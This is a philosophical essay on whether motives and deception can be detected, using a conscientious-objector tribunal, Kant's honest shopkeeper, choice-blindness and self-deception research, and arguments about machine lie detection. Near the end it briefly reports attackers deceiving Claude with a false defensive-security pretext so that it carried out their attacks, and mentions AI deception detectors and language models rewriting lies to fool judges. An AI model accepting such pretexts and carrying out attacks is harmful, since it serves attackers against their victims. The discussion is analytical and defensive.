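A tribunal might learn what the applicant believes about killing, follow his argument about ambulances and see that he is afraid, and still not know why he refused. He could be a convinced pacifist who is also frightened, and either the conviction or the fear alone would make him refuse. Beliefs and plans are easier to find out than motives, because different ones usually lead to different behaviour. A man who thinks the bridge is down takes another road, and a man who plans to emigrate applies for a passport. But people with different motives can make the same plan and carry it out in the same way.

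### The honest shopkeeper

The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child. Kant says this honest service is not enough for us to believe that he acts from duty, because honesty is also good for business. The philosopher Velleman contrasts two shopkeepers whom a customer at the counter can't tell apart. One gives correct change to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people but doesn't because duty forbids it.

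A shopkeeper might also be honest because he is fond of his customers. Kant sets this possibility aside for the merchant, though he thinks such fondness is harder to tell apart from duty than self-interest is. The three motives lead to different conduct only when circumstances change. The table assumes that each shopkeeper has only one motive.

| Who is buying | Acts from duty | Wants to keep customers | Is fond of his customers |
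|---|---|---|---|
| A regular he likes, in a busy shop | Charges fairly | Charges fairly | Charges fairly |
| A regular he dislikes, in a busy shop | Charges fairly | Charges fairly | May cheat |
| A stranger passing through who can't count, with nobody watching | Charges fairly | Cheats | Charges fairly if he takes to the stranger |

Kant describes a similar change of circumstances in another example. A man who has always enjoyed helping people suffers a grief that leaves him unmoved by anyone else's troubles. If he still helps, he does it from duty. Kant argues that his help has moral worth only now, but the example also works as a test of motive, because it removes the man's enjoyment and leaves only duty to produce the act.

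To find a person's motive, we need to know how he acts in different circumstances, especially when he could gain by cheating and nobody would notice. Someone judging a single act rarely knows this, and if the act fits either motive equally well, the Bayesian formula can't help her. The most revealing situation is, by definition, one that nobody else sees. The tribunal can ask the applicant whether he would take a safe desk job at an ordnance depot, but a frightened man can work out what a pacifist would say. His earlier refusal of a well-paid job in a munitions factory is better evidence, because he had no tribunal to impress at the time.

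Even a complete record of such choices might not reveal the real motive. A shopkeeper who would never cheat a stranger may still have charged a regular customer fairly this morning only to keep her business. His record shows that duty would have been enough to make him charge her fairly, but not that it was why he did. Similarly, knowing that either of two guards could have scared off last night's burglar alone doesn't tell us which of them did.

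### Looking into oneself

Kant denies that even the shopkeeper himself can be sure why he is honest. Sometimes the most searching self-examination finds nothing except duty that could have moved us to some great sacrifice. Even then, Kant says, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been "the real determining cause of the will". People like to credit themselves with noble motives, and they may have missed a lower one because they didn't want to find it. Kant concludes that experience can never establish with complete certainty that anyone has acted from duty alone. He leaves open whether anyone does, and he thinks duty binds us either way.

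Kant asks for certainty, which no tribunal expects. An applicant's account of his own motives could be good evidence without being proof. Its strength depends on how often people are right about why they act, which psychologists have tested.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On this view, a person explains her own choice as an onlooker would, by considering what might plausibly have caused it. She is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

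In their best-known experiment, they posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested that it had influenced them, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

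In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on a common belief about what moves readers.

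Nisbett and Wilson also cite Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on bystanders, which comes closer to motives. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely each is to help. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants persistently said it had not.

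These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, and someone could observe her own deciding perfectly well without knowing its cause.

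The objection matters because a motive is a consideration, and no shopper considered a pair better because it was on the right. A shopper may have been right that she chose a pair because it seemed finer, without knowing what made it seem finer. Similarly, an applicant might be right that he refuses because killing seems wrong to him, and not realise that it began to seem wrong on the day his call-up papers came. His motive would still be that killing is wrong, but many tribunals would say they had found a deeper one.

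### Reasons for choices nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could compare only groups, so they could not show that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this for individuals with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the face they had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

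Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers counted every sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards. People missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some reasons applied only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

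*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two products, chose one, and then sampled it again after the experimenters had switched the contents. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a paper survey of moral opinions that used a trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. Although people might be expected to know their moral convictions, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. An applicant who argues well for pacifism may therefore be making up the case as he speaks, even if he is sincere.

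The main criticism of this research is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs on a computer screen. The first experiment had 41 participants, who each saw eight swaps and reported 56% of them at the time. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Participants correctly identified 84%, with few false alarms. The ten who had said nothing during the experiment did as well as the others. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

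Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for others, even when participants didn't report the swap until later. This is strong evidence that many participants noticed at the time, rather than working out afterwards which pictures were wrong by remembering what they had chosen. It can't show that people in the 2005 study noticed too, because they saw a card trick, which is more convincing than a swap on a computer, where anyone might suspect an error.

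The criticism gives more cause to trust people's self-knowledge than to trust the reasons they give. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had knowingly given reasons for choosing a picture they had not chosen. They were going along with what they took to be the procedure, as people also do before tribunals. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence of a speaker's motive, whether he has lost track of his choice or is being cooperative.

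People report what influenced their choices more accurately when they choose deliberately between options with clear features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with estimates of how much each feature had actually mattered, which they got by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices.

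For homes, the average correlation between a person's report and the model's estimate was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was 0.86 in a repeat with new choices. For films it was 0.57. The 147 decision scientists asked beforehand had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all of someone's choices, and earned more money for accuracy, did worse than the person who had made them, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choices that they don't learn by observing their own behaviour.

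This is the best evidence that asking people for their reasons is worthwhile. But the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the choices were about kitchens, which gave participants nothing to hide. Morris and colleagues note that people may not want to know what influences their choices about other people. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight did not predict it. A tribunal therefore can't assume that an applicant who seems to know himself well really does.

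### Self-deception

An applicant may have a strong motive to deceive himself. Suppose he is afraid to fight but would be ashamed to refuse out of fear. He reads pacifist pamphlets eagerly and finds fault with every argument on the other side. He remembers crying over a dead bird when he was six and forgets how much he enjoyed shooting rabbits at sixteen. By the time of the hearing, he believes that his conscience forbids him to fight.

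The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) says that in self-deception, at a minimum, some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it. This looks impossible if it works like deceiving someone else. The deceiver knows the truth and the victim doesn't, so a person who was both would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing. He would also have to fool himself with a trick he knew he was playing.

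Some philosophers answer by dividing the mind. Donald Davidson proposed a modest division, in which a boundary keeps conflicting attitudes apart, while others have proposed a separate part of the self with its own beliefs and aims. Alfred Mele thinks neither is necessary. In one example, a mother, Allison, wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties. On Mele's account, Allison deceives herself if this desire biases how she treats the evidence and so leads her to a false belief, provided that her evidence points the other way and she is aware that the belief may well be false. She doesn't have to intend to deceive herself, or ever believe that her daughter has difficulties.

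The applicant fits this description, so he can mislead the tribunal without lying to it. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it lets people mislead others in this way. A conscious liar has to keep track of the truth while presenting a falsehood, and the effort or the guilty knowledge may show. Someone who believes his own story has nothing to suppress, and others may punish him less if they find out that the story was false.

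Experiments support part of this theory. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants a difficult test, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. In private, these participants overestimated their performance by 50% more than the rest did. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect. People who expected to have to persuade others also looked for information in ways likely to bring them good news, and their extra confidence made them more persuasive. These experiments show that people who stand to gain from persuading others come to believe more of what they want others to believe. However, they concern test results, not motives, and can't show why self-deception evolved.

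A perfect detector of deliberate lies, whether a person or a machine, would therefore pass the self-deceived applicant. The tribunal would have to look instead at his behavior, since self-deceivers may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, the applicant might change the subject whenever someone mentions dangerous civilian work, because an offer of such work would show him what he was really avoiding.

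### Whether there is always an answer

When the tribunal asks for the applicant's real motive, it assumes that he has one. Kant makes the same assumption when he writes of hidden incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes the view behind this assumption, which is that mental states are hidden causes of behaviour, and that we infer them, as physicists infer electrons, because they best explain what we observe. On this view, there is a fact about whether duty or profit moved the shopkeeper, even if nobody ever discovers it.

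Davidson accepted part of this view. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. He argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act. But in later work, such as *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he argued that we can find out what people believe and want only by making sense of them as a whole.

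He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She has to know what the speaker believes to learn what his words mean, and vice versa. She can begin only by assuming that most of his beliefs are true and that he reasons more or less as she would. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*. She needs it because, if she interpreted him as believing mostly false and unconnected things, she would have no good reason to say that he believed anything.

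The same applies to motives. Saying that the applicant refused out of conscience means that conscience fits with the rest of what he has said and done. It explains the quarry job and ten years of Quaker meetings, while fear explains neither. Two interpretations may fit everything equally well. Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the temperature is the same. That comparison would not satisfy the tribunal, because it would exempt the man if his motive was conscience but send him to the army if it was fear.

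A more radical view is that some questions about motives have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think a self-deceived person's attitude may be indeterminate, somewhere between believing and not believing. His motive could be indeterminate too. If he acts like a pacifist in some situations and like a frightened man in others, there may be no fact about whether his real motive is pacifism or fear.

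The causal view seems right about clear cases. If a trader is honest exactly when someone might catch him cheating, then fear of getting caught keeps him honest, however generously we interpret his life. The interpretive view is more plausible for a man whose fear and conscience developed together and have always favored the same actions, because there may never have been an event in his mind that decided between them.

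A machine would have a different task under each view. If motives are causes that exist before anyone looks for them, a machine with a good enough causal model of the applicant could find them, even without a mind. The model would have to predict what he would do if the danger disappeared and everything else stayed the same. A model that had only learned which sort of man usually refuses could not do this.

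If Davidson is right, the machine would also have to judge what makes sense as a reason, because his interpreter relies on her own standards of good reasoning. A language model can apply standards it has learned from people's writing, but we could still ask, as Searle did about the Chinese room, whether doing so amounts to understanding the applicant. We would also have no independent record of motives to check the machine against, so we could compare its interpretation only with other people's. Agreement would be some evidence that the machine was right, but those people might all have found the same story appealing.

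### What machines find in a person's record

Most research on what machines can infer about individuals concerns their traits and opinions. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the pages that more than 58,000 volunteers had liked on Facebook to predict facts about them. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The model predicted these facts without explaining them. For example, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, but nobody supposes that it explains anything about intelligent people.

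Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared such a model's personality ratings of volunteers with ratings by the volunteers' friends. The model's ratings correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' answers to a questionnaire about themselves, while the friends' ratings correlated at 0.49. With about 300 likes, the model did better than the average spouse.

Language models can use a person's own words to predict how that person would answer questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On a large social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

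A larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built models of individual people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the models. The models' answers were about 75% accurate, but models given only basic facts such as age and sex were just as accurate. Although the detailed information did help to show how one person differed from another, the correlation between people's answers and their models' answers was only about 0.2. That correlation matters more for a tribunal than the accuracy figure, because a tribunal has to judge a particular man rather than men of his age and background in general.

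All four studies test prediction, and they mostly predict what people say about themselves. This seriously limits what they can show about motives. If a man has wrongly convinced himself that he acts from conscience, a model that imitates him perfectly will reproduce his mistake, and the researchers will score its answer as correct.

The model that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices comes closer to finding a motive. It uses only a person's 100 choices, not what they say, to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. This works because the features varied independently, so a large home sometimes had a bad kitchen and sometimes a good one. Each person was effectively put through the shopkeeper's test a hundred times. But the researchers decided in advance which nine features might matter, and they treated the model's estimates as the truth, so the study can't show that the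 model identified people's motives more accurately than they did themselves.

An experiment can separate danger from duty, but nobody arranges a man's ordinary life that way. A machine with years of his messages, purchases and job applications might still find occasions when only one of the two gave him a reason to refuse, including some when he thought nobody was watching. It could examine far more of his life than a tribunal could in an afternoon. But if every dangerous thing he ever refused was also something he thought wrong, more data of the same kind would not help, and the machine would have to guess whether he refused out of fear or conscience, or leave the question open.

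## The argument that only a mind can detect deception

A tribunal that can't tell fear from conscience might still find out whether the applicant is lying. If he knows he is afraid and says he isn't, he has something to hide, and his efforts to hide it may give him away. A machine could presumably look for such signs. But there is an argument that nothing without a mind could detect a lie, however many signs it had to go on:

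1. To deceive someone is to intend that person to believe something false.
2. To detect deception is therefore to recognise that intention.
3. Only something that has intentions can recognise an intention.

If all this is right, a machine without intentions can't detect deception.

The first step is the usual definition of deception, under which a detector can't simply check whether statements are true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on studying how AI models work internally, gives examples of deception without words, such as a footballer's feint, and of false statements that aren't lies, such as those in jokes, novels and role play.

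The claim that only something with intentions can recognise one is harder to defend. To recognise an intention as an intention, an observer has to think that somebody is aiming at something, which a thing with no thoughts about anything can't do. But thinking about aims is different from having them, and a creature that only watched and never wanted anything might still notice that others did. A safer premise is that recognising an intention requires thoughts about something. This leaves open whether feelings are needed, and it excludes machines only if they have no such thoughts. Philosophers disagree about whether they do.

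### Picking out lies without grasping them

The more serious problem is that "recognise" is ambiguous. Suppose a border guard has orders to stop anyone whose passport has a certain misprint, and that all spies, and only spies, carry such passports. The guard recognises spies in the sense that he stops every one of them, but not in the sense of knowing that they are spies.

Detecting deception can likewise mean either picking out the cases in which someone intends to deceive or grasping that the person has that intention. Grasping an intention requires thinking about it, so it is plausible that recognising an intention in the second sense takes thoughts. But a detector that reliably picks out liars has detected them in the first sense, which is the one that matters for catching them. The argument works only if picking out the right cases always requires grasping what they have in common, and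 often it doesn't.

Banks use programs to detect card fraud. A typical program learns from past payments that people have marked as genuine or fraudulent, then estimates how likely a new payment is to be fraudulent. If a card normally used for groceries in Leeds is used to buy three laptops in Lisbon within an hour, the program may block it. A thief who uses the card this way is deceiving the shops, because he intends them to believe that he owns it. The program can detect the fraud from amounts, places and times, without representing what he wants anyone to believe.

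Signature comparison works similarly. Software can measure the shape of a signature and, if the person signs on a tablet, the pen's speed and pressure. It then compares the new signature with earlier ones and calculates how far they differ. A forger who copies the shape well may still draw it too slowly.

A defender of the argument could say that these programs detect unusual payments and slow signatures, and that only people detect the deception. The bank's program may also block the real owner when she loses her luggage on holiday in Lisbon. Someone who considered what a thief would want might avoid that mistake, or might make it too. But the mistake only affects how accurate the program is. If such errors meant that a method didn't detect deception at all, people wouldn't detect it either.

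The defender could also point out that people supplied the program's examples. Programs that judge the truthfulness of statements depend on people in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) explains that such programs learn to connect features of language with labels that mark which statements were true. Somebody therefore had to know what counted as deception when the program was built, but that person need not have recognised anyone's intention from the evidence the program uses. A cardholder can report that she didn't make a payment, and a researcher knows who is lying in an experiment because she told them to lie. Once the program has learned from these cases, it can pick out new ones that no person has examined.

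Programs that detect sarcasm show that detecting deception may take little understanding. Sarcasm isn't deception, but it also depends on what the speaker intends. An article in The Conversation describes researchers who train a neural network, a program that adjusts its own settings as it learns, on posts that their writers have labelled as sarcastic. The researchers don't aim to teach it the two meanings of a sarcastic remark, and the article says that meaning is "of no relevance whatsoever" to the task.

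Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. In response, many hosts have evolved to recognise and throw out foreign eggs, and many cuckoos have evolved eggs that look like the hosts'. According to *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, at least 60% of cuckoo eggs mimic those of one or more host species.

The African cuckoo imitates the fork-tailed drongo's eggs almost perfectly. But drongo eggs vary a good deal in colour and pattern, and these differences act as signatures, so a cuckoo's egg may look exactly like a drongo's egg and still not match the others in the nest. *When perfection isn't enough* measured the colours and patterns of both species' eggs, tested which eggs drongos would reject, and used the results to simulate what would happen to cuckoo eggs placed in randomly chosen nests. It concludes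 that signatures and rejection together are a highly effective defence.

A drongo probably has experiences, but we don't need to suppose that it thinks about the cuckoo's intentions. However, the cuckoo presumably doesn't intend the drongo to believe anything, so under the argument's definition it isn't deceiving anyone, and the drongo has only detected a foreign egg. The card thief is a better counterexample because he intends to deceive.

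The philosopher Wittgenstein imagined a human version of the border guard, a person who can't see expressions in faces (discussed in Proudfoot, 2013, *Can a Robot Smile?*). Such a person might work out what a photographed face expresses from its geometry. He might lack the concept of a hesitant look but have another concept that applied to exactly the same faces. Wittgenstein also suggested that there would be no such substitute concept for some expressions. If he is right, we can't tell from the definition of deception whether a detector with no grasp of intentions could pick out every kind of lie, and we would have to test it on each kind.

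Researchers who hope to detect AI deception by monitoring what happens inside a model face a related problem. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the question of how a description such as "deceiving" relates to a description of the model's mechanism. A program could raise an alarm whenever it found a certain pattern of activity. To trust the alarm, people would first have to establish that the pattern accompanies deception rather than, say, role play or honest error. That requires understanding what deception is, but the people who build and check the program can supply that understanding even if the program has none.

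### Evidence that nobody can put into words

Fraud leaves records that a program can measure, but a man's sincerity may show only in how he pauses before speaking about his brother. Many people would say that a listener has to sense such sincerity, and Wittgenstein gives the best account of why they might be right.

Near the end of *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, Wittgenstein asks whether anyone can be an expert on whether expressions of feeling are genuine. He answers that some people judge better than others, and that those who know people better generally make more accurate predictions. In a passage quoted in *Wittgenstein on the Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental* (Sorgiovanni, 2020), he says that people learn this from experience rather than by taking a course, perhaps with somebody giving them "the right tip" from time to time. He says that there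 are also rules, but that they "do not form a system" and take experience to use well.

One such rule might be that a rushed apology is usually insincere. Sorgiovanni points out that someone who is nervous or late for a train may rush a sincere one. We could add these exceptions to the rule, but the longer rule would always fail in some cases. He compares the experienced judge to an art critic who can recognise a painter's work at sight. The critic may have started with rules of thumb about brushwork and colour. After studying hundreds of paintings, she can also see when the rules mislead.

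Wittgenstein calls the evidence such people use *imponderable*, and says it includes "subtleties of glance, of gesture, of tone". He might tell a genuine loving look from a pretended one but be unable to describe the difference. *Music as Knowledge of Human Beings* (Guter, 2023) quotes a definition by the philosopher Michel ter Hark, on which imponderable evidence can make us certain of someone's state of mind although we can't specify what in their behaviour makes us certain.

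A tribunal member who has heard hundreds of applicants might be certain in this way that a man is sincere, yet fail to convince a colleague who heard the same words. On Wittgenstein's view, neither need be careless or irrational. This is awkward for a tribunal, which has to give reasons, because a member who judges sincerity well may look just like one who is merely confident. Wittgenstein mentions checking whether a person's judgments lead to correct predictions, and anyone can check a machine's judgments in the same way.

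He also seems to have had in mind a closer relationship than a hearing allows. Zamuner, in *Treating the Sceptic with Genuine Expression of Feeling*, argues that spotting pretence often depends on knowing the person and what has happened to him recently. In his example, a man meets his old friend Tom, who seems cheerful. The man has heard that Tom is getting divorced and is deeply depressed, and he knows Tom well enough to recognise signs of tension in his behaviour, so he concludes that Tom is pretending. A stranger would have thought Tom was cheerful, and the members of the tribunal are strangers to the applicant. If this kind of acquaintance is essential, they lack it as much as a machine does.

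### Whether one has to share the life

Some readers of Wittgenstein think that his account excludes machines. Monk (1999), in *Wittgenstein's forgotten lesson*, says that understanding a person means being able to tell, for example, whether he means what he says and whether his feelings are genuine or feigned. He compares this to understanding music. To recognise expressive playing, a listener needs a culture, which includes shared practices and an ability to hear the connections that others in it hear. Wittgenstein called such a shared background a *form of life*. Monk thinks that understanding sentences also requires a shared culture. He argues that computers don't understand sentences because they can't take part in the culture the sentences belong to, and that making computers more complex would not change this.

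Proudfoot makes a similar argument about Kismet, a robot head built to interact with people through facial expressions. Its mouth could take the shape of a smile, but she argues that a smile needs surroundings that make it friendly, kind or malicious, and that Kismet's life had almost none. She concludes that Kismet was also "mind-blind" to the expressions of others, because it lacked the general familiarity with human behaviour needed to see an expression.

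Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies the idea to language models. When a witness says something, other people can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold her responsible if it turns out to be false. A language model produces sentences that people can use, but on Fenoglio's account it makes no commitments, and only people decide whether its output counts as correct or justified. He says this would remain true however capable the models became, but leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine a different standing.

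Fenoglio's argument concerns whether a machine's verdict could count as a judgment the machine is responsible for. He says its conclusions hold whatever the machine can do, so it gives no reason to expect a machine to miss lies. Proudfoot's argument does concern ability, but Kismet had almost no information about human life, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of it. She would probably reply that learning from descriptions of human life is not the same as taking part in it. That seems right for smiling, but it is less clear for telling when somebody else's smile is false.

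Monk says that we judge whether a child understands "put this piece of paper in the bin" by whether she behaves appropriately, for instance by putting it there. He doesn't think she needs a theory or any special inner process. If behaviour is the test for a child, Monk needs a reason not to use it for a machine. He could answer that the child's act counts as understanding only because she is growing up among people who give and follow instructions. That may be correct about the word "understanding", but it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at the task.

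### Learning from examples

Wittgenstein's remarks about rules count against a program that judges apologies from a written list of signs. Such a program would fail for the reasons Sorgiovanni gives, since nobody could complete the list. But neural networks don't work from such a list. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that computer scientists adopted them because listing the rules had proved impractical, if not impossible. They show the network labelled examples, much as an adult points at things and names them for a child, and the network adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels. Demichelis thinks these engineers have in a way proved Wittgenstein right about how people learn to use words, though he declines to say that the machine "understands".

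Like Wittgenstein's expert, a neural network learns from cases, can't fully state what it has learned, and applies it to cases unlike those it learned from. So a machine may be able to use the evidence even if nobody can put it into words. In the blog post *Lie detection and language models*, Philosophy bear (2026) reports that a language model could often tell real from feigned liking when it had enough information about the speaker.

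Demichelis also describes a well-known danger of learning from examples, which is that a program may learn the wrong feature. Researchers found that a program could identify wolves by the snow around them, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. He compares this to a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and who can't be sure whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. A program trained on the records of past tribunals might learn that sincere applicants speak like educated men, if earlier tribunals tended to believe educated men. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the program's settings, but testers might discover it by giving the program the same statement in different accents.

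People can learn the wrong lesson too, especially if they never find out when they were wrong. Wittgenstein notes that when someone confesses to having pretended, we normally accept the confession and don't suspect a further pretence. Such confessions could show people whom they had misjudged, and could also correct the labels on a machine's training examples. But few applicants who have deceived a tribunal later admit it, so a tribunal member who has heard hundreds of cases may have learned very little about sincerity, and a machine trained on her decisions would learn to reproduce her judgments.

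### When liars learn what the detector looks for

Another argument that detecting deception takes a mind is that liars, unlike wolves, may learn what gives them away. On this argument, any fixed method stops working once deceivers know about it, and only someone who can think about what the deceiver is thinking can keep up.

A method of detecting lies can stop working once liars learn about it. Suppose that half of 200 applicants are lying, and that 60% of liars give vague dates, compared with 20% of truthful applicants. Then 60 liars and 20 truthful applicants will be vague, so a vague applicant has a 75% chance of being a liar. If liars learn this and start to memorise dates, so that only 20% of them are vague, then 20 liars and 20 truthful applicants will give vague dates. A vague applicant now has a 50% chance of being a liar, the same as applicants overall.

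| How often liars are vague | Chance that a vague applicant is lying | Chance that a precise applicant is lying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 67% | 43% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 54% |

In the last row, liars have become so precise that vagueness is now a sign of honesty. A tribunal still using the old figures would believe that three in four vague applicants were lying, when only one in five were.

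The tribunal would also find it hard to notice the change. At first, 80 of the 200 applicants are vague. After the liars learn to memorise dates, only 40 are. But the number would also fall to 40 if every liar stayed at home and 200 truthful men applied. From this number alone, the tribunal can't tell whether the test has deterred all the liars or no longer catches any. To find out, it needs some cases where it learns the truth by other means.

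Liars can now use a language model to disguise their lies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), a language model rewrote false stories to fool either human or machine judges. Both kinds of judge did no better than chance when the rewriting was aimed at them, but still beat chance when it was not. This suggests that fooling a person and a program at the same time might be harder, although a liar could try to write for both.

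### Getting ahead of the liar again

The tribunal can respond by looking for evidence from before the applicant had any reason to prepare, such as old letters or his refusal of the munitions job. Finding it requires access to records and some idea of what would be relevant, and a machine may be better than a person at searching those records.

The tribunal can also ask something the liar hasn't foreseen. An applicant who falsely claims to have attended Quaker meetings for ten years will have read about Quaker beliefs, but he may not know where people put their wet coats or who tends to speak for too long. Suppose half of liars stumble over such a question, but only 10% of truthful applicants do. If half of all applicants lie, an applicant who stumbles has an 83% chance of lying, even though the tribunal can no longer learn anything from his dates. Once liars learn of the question, this figure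 will fall too, and the tribunal will need another question.

The tribunal can surprise the liar without being cleverer than he is. It could write a thousand questions about ordinary life in a Quaker meeting and roll dice to choose among them. However well a liar understands people, he can't predict which question will come up. The drongos' defence is similar, because a cuckoo that matches drongo eggs in general can't match every nest. In both cases, variety protects the detector, which doesn't have to guess the deceiver's thoughts.

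Someone still has to write good questions, and a model of what the liar wants helps with that. He wants exemption, so he will prepare whatever he thinks the tribunal cares about and neglect the rest. The best question is one the liar had no reason to study and would answer differently from a truthful man. A program could look for such questions by estimating how each kind of applicant would answer and choosing the questions where their answers differ most. Inverse planning uses the same reasoning to infer goals from actions, but here the program would use it to choose what evidence to collect.

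Researchers are trying to train machines to reason about deceivers in this way. *AVCORP* (2026) describes training data for a detector that would connect the tactics in a conversation with what each party believes about the other's beliefs. Annotators can label utterances with any of 37 tactics drawn from theories of deception. One reason for the work is that people deceive AI systems. *AVCORP* mentions attackers who told Anthropic's Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity company and doing defensive testing. Claude believed the story, or at least acted on it, and carried out their attacks.

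That failure shows that a model can discuss people's motives fluently and still not be suspicious when it should be. It doesn't show that Claude was fooled because it lacked feelings, since con artists fool people in the same way. Claude might have detected the deception if it had considered who else would tell this story, and what a real security company could easily prove that an impostor could not.

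None of these ways of restoring detection obviously needs conscious experience. Searching old records and rolling dice don't even need thoughts about anything, although choosing which records to search may. Modelling the liar's aims comes closest to needing a mind, because the detector has to represent what he wants and what he expects the tribunal to ask. If having thoughts about something is what makes a mind, and successful detection requires modelling the liar's aims, then it requires a mind. But a machine that modelled those aims well would then be evidence that machines have minds in that sense, so the argument would no longer exclude them.

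Feelings could still help in practice. Someone who has been frightened may guess more quickly which questions a frightened liar will dread. To show that feelings are essential, a defender of the argument would have to find questions that only a being that feels fear could think of, and that nobody could learn from what frightened people have said and written.

### Minds and the arms race

Some biologists think that human intelligence evolved partly through a contest between deceivers and those they tried to deceive. The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected work on the social origins of intelligence in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). An animal that lives in a group can gain food or mates by misleading the others, and one that detects the deception loses less. Each improvement in deception makes detection more useful, and vice versa. Over many generations, the contest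 could favour larger brains and the ability to think about what others think. Von Hippel and Trivers extend this idea, arguing that people came to deceive themselves to avoid being detected when they deceive others.

Byrne and Whiten reported that a young baboon watched an adult dig up food, looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother came running and chased the adult away, and he ate the food the adult had left behind. He may have wanted his mother to believe that he was under attack, or he may only have learned that screaming near an adult with food often gets him the food. Behaviour that looks like deception can come from a simpler process with the same effect, which is a problem both for observers of animals and for the argument about detection.

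Even if the evolutionary story is true, it explains how one kind of detector arose, and other kinds may also work. A contest between deceivers and detectors can have very different results, depending on what each side can vary. The contest between cuckoos and their hosts, for example, produced distinctive egg markings and a habit of throwing out eggs that look wrong. Human ancestors couldn't mark their children this way or search bank records. The fact that they came to rely on guessing each other's thoughts doesn't show that a detector with other resources would have to do the same.

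The story also doesn't guarantee that people detect lies well, because the same evolution that made them suspicious would have made them good liars. If this evolution took place mainly among individuals who met every day and remembered past deceptions, people may be better at judging neighbours and relatives than a stranger who appears before a tribunal for an afternoon.

The comparison with cuckoos does give some support to the argument from adaptation. Cuckoo eggs change over many generations, so a host can rely on recognition that also changes slowly. A liar can change his story within a day, so a detector updated once a year may be out of date for most of that year. A person can grow suspicious during a conversation and try something new. To match her, a machine would have to adjust as quickly and detect when its old method had stopped working.

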